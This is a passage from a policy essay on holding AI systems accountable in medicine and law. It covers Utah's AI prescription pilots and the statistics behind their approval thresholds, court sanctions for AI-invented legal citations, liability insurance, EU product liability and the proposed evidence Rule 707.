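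The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this problem. It lists facts that a full medical record might contain but Surescripts lacks, including recent test results, a new diagnosis, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also concedes that such facts matter most for chronic illness, which the pilot covers. The office still recommended requiring Doctronic only to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and to ask those who refuse why. A strict requirement would have shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

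The office's best argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very thorough either. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results, and in most states a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. If so, a fair test would compare the AI's renewals with those of a typical clinic. The pilot has no such comparison group, and the office admits it has no precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals.

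Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them.

To measure correctness, the state could give independent physicians the full medical records of a random sample of patients and ask them to decide on each renewal without knowing what the AI recommended. It could also have actors pose as patients with a known reason not to renew, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one, and count how many of these cases the system escalates. Both would cost more than counting agreements, but the state would learn more from a few hundred such cases than from thousands of approvals by physicians who see only the AI's notes.

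### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that at each refill a clinician must reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Without that review, it argues, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

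The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because it was in phase one, with a physician reviewing every refill. They also promised that phase two wouldn't begin until phase one had shown consistent safety.

This is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, but only during phase one, and the board was mainly worried about refills that no clinician reassesses. It also does not define what would count as consistent safety.

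About three months into the prescription-renewal pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the cases in which the AI and the physicians disagreed carried at most a minor to moderate risk. But a physician had approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The lack of reported incidents is therefore evidence that the AI is safe with physician review, but only weak evidence that it is safe without it.

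The board's criticism led to changes. Doctors and pharmacists had reviewed the drug list before the launch and removed several risky drugs, but flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, was still on it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about this and other drugs. The office then proposed removing flecainide. It also asked that patients on certain blood thinners be questioned about bleeding before any renewal and see a physician regularly afterward. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug. Critics found the flecainide problem by reading the list. It might have taken a long time to show up in the agreement rate, because few of the first 250 patients would have been taking the drug.

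The critics also got a say in what comes next. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists and none was a doctor. In June, members of the licensing board discussed forming a group to work with the AI office (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026), and Fierce Healthcare reports that the board and the office have since set one up.

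Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, although Doctronic had told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Most of the agreement's 12 months had passed by then, but the state can extend it once, by up to 12 more months.

Changes to the system could weaken the evidence from phase one. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found many escalations overly cautious. This would help the 87 patients in the table whom the AI escalated unnecessarily. But the AI couldn't tell them apart from the 193 it was right to escalate, so a less cautious version will probably approve some of the 193 too. Nobody will know how many until physicians have reviewed the new version's decisions. The state should therefore treat such a change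 as a reason to repeat phase one.

### Acne creams

Nolla Health's AI does more than Doctronic's, because it chooses the treatment, but its mistakes are likely to do less harm. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers eight medicines applied to the skin. Patients scan their face with an app and fill in their medical history, and the software scores their acne and picks a treatment. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients, among others.

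Nolla's stages resemble Doctronic's. Two physicians licensed in Utah review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends out prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies with approved pilots, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

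Weekly retrospective review is also easier to defend for acne creams than for heart drugs. If a physician notices on Friday that a patient received the wrong cream on Monday, the patient has probably had a few days of sore skin, whereas a patient who received the wrong dose of a blood thinner could already be in hospital.

### What a pass mark can prove

Suppose Nolla may advance if the physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions for the first 100 patients and none of the first 500 patients comes to serious harm. Both samples are small, so these conditions are less demanding than they sound.

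With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A system with a true rate of 8% would pass the test 18% of the time, while one with a rate of 4% would fail it 21% of the time. The 4% rate is close to Nolla's own estimate. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests.

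Utah has set a stricter pass mark for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall below these thresholds.

| Rule | Most disagreements allowed | True disagreement rate compatible with that number |
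|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of 100 | 5 | about 2% to 11% |
| More than 98% of 250 | 4 | about 0.4% to 4% |
| More than 99% of 1,000 | 9 | about 0.4% to 1.7% |

Larger samples clearly help, but the higher pass mark of 98% may be unrealistic. If two careful physicians agree on only 88% of renewals, as Doctronic's figures suggest, even a perfect AI could not reach 98% agreement with a physician who judged each case independently. It could reach 98% only with physicians who accepted its recommendation when in doubt. Physicians may agree much more often on renewing an antidepressant, which may be a simpler decision, but the state should check this before it treats 98% as proof of safety. It could do so by having two physicians decide the same cases separately before either sees the AI's recommendation.

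A single agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Five disagreements about whether a gel should be slightly stronger are less worrying than one prescription for a patient who should not have received the drug. Reporting disagreements by severity, as Doctronic has partly done, is more informative than raising the pass mark.

The condition about serious harm is even harder to test with so few patients. By the 3/n rule that auditors use, 500 patients without serious harm are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 patients. The first 100 patients should hardly count, because physicians approved their prescriptions beforehand. The other 400 give an upper limit of 0.75%, which rises to 1.5% if the company hears about only half of all serious harms.

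Dermatologists have used drugs like these acne creams for years and know their side effects, so nobody seriously expects the creams to harm one patient in 70, but the pilot hasn't ruled that rate out. The evidence for letting Nolla continue therefore comes mostly from the choice of drugs. If the company later wants to prescribe pills, it can't cite 500 patients without serious harm as evidence that its judgement is safe, since even poor judgement would rarely cause serious harm with creams. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company is already exploring birth control.

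The final stage has a different weakness, because what a 10% sample can prove depends on the number of prescriptions in it. If Nolla writes 200 prescriptions a month, the physician will read 20, and finding no errors will be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. If it writes 10,000, she will read 1,000, and the limit will be 0.3%. A small service should therefore check a larger share than a big one, at least until it has a long record with the same version of the system.

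### Small debts in England

When the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, the debt recovery firm whose client won at Wandsworth, it focused less on counting cases and more on limiting what the system may do. It bans the system from proposing case law and requires the client to approve each step.

The ban on case law works like Utah's ban on controlled substances. It rules out invented precedents, the best-known error in AI-drafted court papers, without anyone having to measure how often the system produces them. Such limits are particularly valuable for a new system because they work from the first day. They do not prevent other errors, such as leaving out a fact that would have helped the client.

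The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. It confirms that the client wants the letter sent, but it is not expert review. A builder who is owed £3,000 can check the amount, the dates and the debtor's name, and may well know these better than any lawyer, but he can't tell whether the claim relies on the right legal basis or whether the defence to a counterclaim omits something important.

Philip Young's plan to move from checking everything to checking samples would also be difficult with only about 600 claims in a little over a year. If the firm checked 10% of them and found no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to check about 300 claims, or half of them. In April 2026, according to Young, lawyers were still checking every document a language model had drafted.

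## Who answers for errors

When the SRA, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, it announced that named solicitors would be responsible for all the system's outputs "and for anything that goes wrong". The firm therefore can't blame the software for a mistake in a letter. Most professions similarly hold whoever signs the work responsible for it, regardless of what tools they used or who helped them.

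### What a signature certifies

American federal courts have applied this rule to AI more often than almost anyone else. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. People who represent themselves certify the same thing, so they are responsible for any brief they file, even if ChatGPT wrote it.

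The rule does not mention software, and judges have not objected to AI as such. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still ensure that what they file is accurate.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer who was struggling to find a relevant precedent asked ChatGPT and cited the nonexistent decision it suggested without confirming that it was real, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* (2024). A federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read every authority they rely on. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other way" to make sure that an argument has a basis in law, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors.

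The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from the same year, is more flexible and allows lighter checks on a tool that has done well in tests. The two are compatible because the opinion is general advice, while *Park* sets a minimum for court filings. Under the opinion, if a research tool had produced 10,000 citations without inventing one, a lawyer could reasonably skim its summary of the law for an internal memo. Under *Park*, she would still have to open every case before citing it to a court.

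The signer is responsible even if a colleague did the work. Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes an immigration appeal in which about half of the cited cases either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. The lawyer who signed the brief said he had not reviewed it and that another lawyer had written it with AI. The court fined the signer $5,000 and only admonished the lawyer who wrote the brief.

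Some people want lawyers to sign a separate certification about AI. The committee responsible for Rule 11 was due to discuss this in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the committee's agenda materials recommended against the idea because the current rule already gives courts the tools they need. That seems right, since a lawyer who signs the existing certification without checking the work would probably sign a second one the same way.

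### From a reprimand to a default judgment

Penalties for breaking the rule usually range from $1,500 to $5,000, according to a New York magistrate judge cited by Bloomberg Government, though some courts now demand thousands more.

The Seventh Circuit imposed one of the milder penalties in *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026. A lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist and included an invented quotation. She denied using AI, described herself as "way too technologically challenged" to try, and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges thought this plausible, partly because the errors were few and mainly supported a point that nobody disputed. She had also apologised and accepted responsibility, so they admonished her publicly and imposed no further penalty.

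The judges also criticised the opposing lawyers, though less strongly, for failing to notice the fake cases. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) points out that the criticism did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's citations. A client therefore can't count on the other side to check her lawyer's work.

*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* ended in a default judgment after a lawyer filed fake citations three times. Because Judge Failla imposed the sanctions on her own initiative, she had to find that he had acted in bad faith, but she did not need proof that he knew the cases were fake. She explained that courts can infer bad faith from conscious avoidance, which means being aware that a fact is highly probable but avoiding confirming it. She found that the lawyer either knew that his way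 of using AI would produce false citations or was aware that it very probably would.

Before ending a case as a punishment, courts in her circuit generally weigh five factors:

- whether the lawyer acted in intentional bad faith
- how much the misconduct harmed the other parties
- whether it was a pattern or an isolated incident
- whether and when he corrected it
- whether he is likely to do it again

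Failla found that all five counted against him. She gave particular weight to the pattern, because he kept filing unchecked citations after she had warned him.

Other courts have restricted lawyers' right to practise. The law firm Steptoe reports that in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented decisions, the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years. In the same month, June 2026, another appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers who had defended fabrications in their briefs as typos.

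These sanctions depend mostly on how badly the lawyer behaved, including after the error was discovered, and only partly on how bad the work was. That makes sense if the aim is to discipline lawyers, but an invented case is equally useless to the client whether her lawyer copied it in good faith or ignored three warnings.

### Who bears the loss

In *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the client, Affable Avenue. The misconduct she describes was the lawyer's, but she relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision that binds each party to its lawyer's actions. Affable lost the case without a trial, and the court will decide later how much it owes.

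The money the lawyer had to pay went to another defendant's lawyer, who had found and reported the fake cases, and the client received none of it. According to National Law Review, the judge cut the fees in that award by 10%, mainly because the offending lawyer worked alone and had limited means. Anyone who relies on a professional's liability may find that the professional can't pay.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), the remedy for the client, Affable, is presumably a malpractice suit against its lawyer. Such suits are hard to win, because a client generally has to prove both that the lawyer was careless and that a competent one would have got a better result. Affable may recover little if its defence was weak anyway.

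### When nobody reviewed the work

All of these cases involved a lawyer who should have read the document. Services that plan to do without expert review have to assign responsibility in another way.

Garfield has named solicitors who answer to the regulator for every document, including any they haven't read. Like all regulated firms, it must also carry a minimum level of insurance to protect clients. A client therefore has someone to complain about and a source of compensation, neither of which she would have if she used a chatbot on her own.

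Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI. Salivio (2026) reports in *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* that the company claims this gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a doctor who prescribes. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company would "take the risk" whether or not the AI had caused a patient's problem. What a patient would receive depends on the policy's limits and conditions, which the article doesn't give.

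Nolla Health's acne prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no clinician wrote them. The name is useful to a pharmacist who has a question. But beyond the first 100 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions only after they have gone out. If the named clinician is liable for a bad prescription, she is answering for a decision she had no chance to stop. If she isn't liable, her name may mislead patients into thinking she made the decision.

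Of these arrangements, insurance comes closest to providing evidence of quality, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Doctronic planned to charge $4 per renewal at first. If the whole fee went to its insurer and the average payout was $400,000, the insurer would break even at one claim per 100,000 renewals. Selling the policy at that price would suggest that the insurer expected fewer claims than that.

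However, claims are much rarer than injuries. If only one in 50 seriously injured patients received a payout, one paid claim per 100,000 renewals would mean one serious injury per 2,000. A start-up may also pay more for insurance than it earns from renewals, in which case its low price isn't evidence of low risk. An insurer's estimate would be more informative if the insurer published the premium and the tests behind it.

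Some insurers prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion that extends to professional liability. A client whose lawyer relies on unreviewed AI drafts should therefore ask whether the lawyer's policy covers errors in them, since ordinary malpractice insurance may not.

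Insurers have good reason to worry about correlated errors. If an invalid clause written by one model caused $1 billion in losses, a policy with a $10 million limit would cover 1% of them.

### Suing the developer

A client could also try to hold the model's developer responsible. Developers' terms of service usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy and limit what users can recover, and American courts have not settled whether a model's text counts as a product under product liability law.

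The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer who was not careless can still be liable for harm from a defective system. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

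This would help a patient whose AI-written prescription contained a dangerous dose, but it would do little for the heirs of someone with a badly drafted will. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss but not purely financial loss, which is what most errors in contracts, tax returns and court papers cause. Its preamble also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and courts will have to decide how far that exclusion applies to chatbot output. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt unless they supply it commercially.

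### A reliability test for machine evidence

Liability law determines who pays after an error. A proposed American rule of evidence would require proof of reliability before a court could rely on an AI's conclusion.

In federal courts, Rule 702 sets conditions for expert witnesses, including any AI tools they use, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert reports a machine's conclusion. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

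Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. If a party offered an AI's output without an expert, and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the party would have to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

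National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the rule-makers' example of an AI diagnostic report that is offered in a malpractice case and concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

The party would have to show that each condition is more likely than not true. The judge must think it more likely than not that the method is reliable, but the rule does not specify how low its error rate has to be. A method that is right 51% of the time would not necessarily pass.

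The committee revised the draft in May 2026 after public comments, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new text. A party would now ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Judges would consider whether the training data represents the people involved, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

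Judges should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and show, for instance with validation studies, that it rarely errs. The committee's position is close to what philosophers call reliabilism, in which a good record can make up for a missing explanation.

People have raised several objections to the rule:

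The proposal is too broad. The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued would literally include a computer printout. A trial lawyers' association had similar concerns about location data and surveillance footage. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, but defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. A satnav that predicts an arrival time would seem to qualify. Baker Botts reported that invited speakers at an October 2026 meeting were still struggling to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

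The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the proposed rule's original text would lead parties to offer unreliable AI output. In Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replies that parties can already offer AI evidence without an expert. Her reply is convincing because the rule would add a condition to what current law permits.

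People disagree about whether courts need a rule yet for AI evidence offered without an expert. One witness, in testimony included in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that people are already presenting AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. A search of published decisions can't settle whether this is happening, because judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody objected to.

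The rule would be expensive. Parties with little money might be unable to hire an expert to analyse or challenge a complex system. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) adds that vendors are reluctant to disclose their methods, while a hearing would probably require their error rates, training data and validation studies. This is a real burden, but it may also be the rule's main benefit, because few other proposals would give vendors a comparable reason to publish such figures.

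The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. In May, the committee postponed publishing the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technical experts, which it did in October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

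### What liability adds

Liability gives professionals a reason to be careful, but fines alone may be too small. Suppose it costs a lawyer $600 of her time to look up every case in an AI-drafted brief. If 10% of such briefs contain an invented case and courts notice half of those, a $5,000 fine costs her an average of $250 per unchecked brief. The fine would have to exceed $12,000 before checking saved her money. These figures are hypothetical, and most lawyers also care about their clients, reputation and licence, but the weakness of fines may be why judges who keep seeing the same mistake have turned to suspensions.

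Lawyers have much less incentive to check for errors that are hard to notice. If 10% of briefs misdescribe a real case and courts notice only 5% of those, the fine would have to exceed $120,000 to make checking worthwhile, even if it cost no more than checking for invented cases. Liability therefore pushes lawyers to look for invented cases first, although misdescribed cases and omissions may do more damage.

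A company's willingness to accept liability can also be evidence of quality. A company that promises to pay for every error, and can afford to, will lose a lot of money if its system is bad, so it has a strong reason to find out whether it is. A company with no assets can make the same promise at no cost. Even a wealthy company's promise is only indirect evidence, because the company may be wrong about its system or may have decided that paying claims is cheaper than preventing errors.

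Naming a responsible person can make unreviewed work look safer than it is. Suppose a solicitor must approve 200 AI-drafted letters in a seven-hour day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she has time to check only 21 of them. Putting her name on the other 179 lets clients blame her for errors she had no real chance to catch, but it doesn't make the letters any more likely to be right.

A fairer arrangement would make the solicitor responsible for what she can control, such as which system the firm uses, what tests it has passed, how many letters she samples and when to stop using it. If a letter was wrong, the regulator would examine those decisions and the evidence behind them. The firm and its insurer should compensate the client in any case, who had even less chance of catching the error than the solicitor did.
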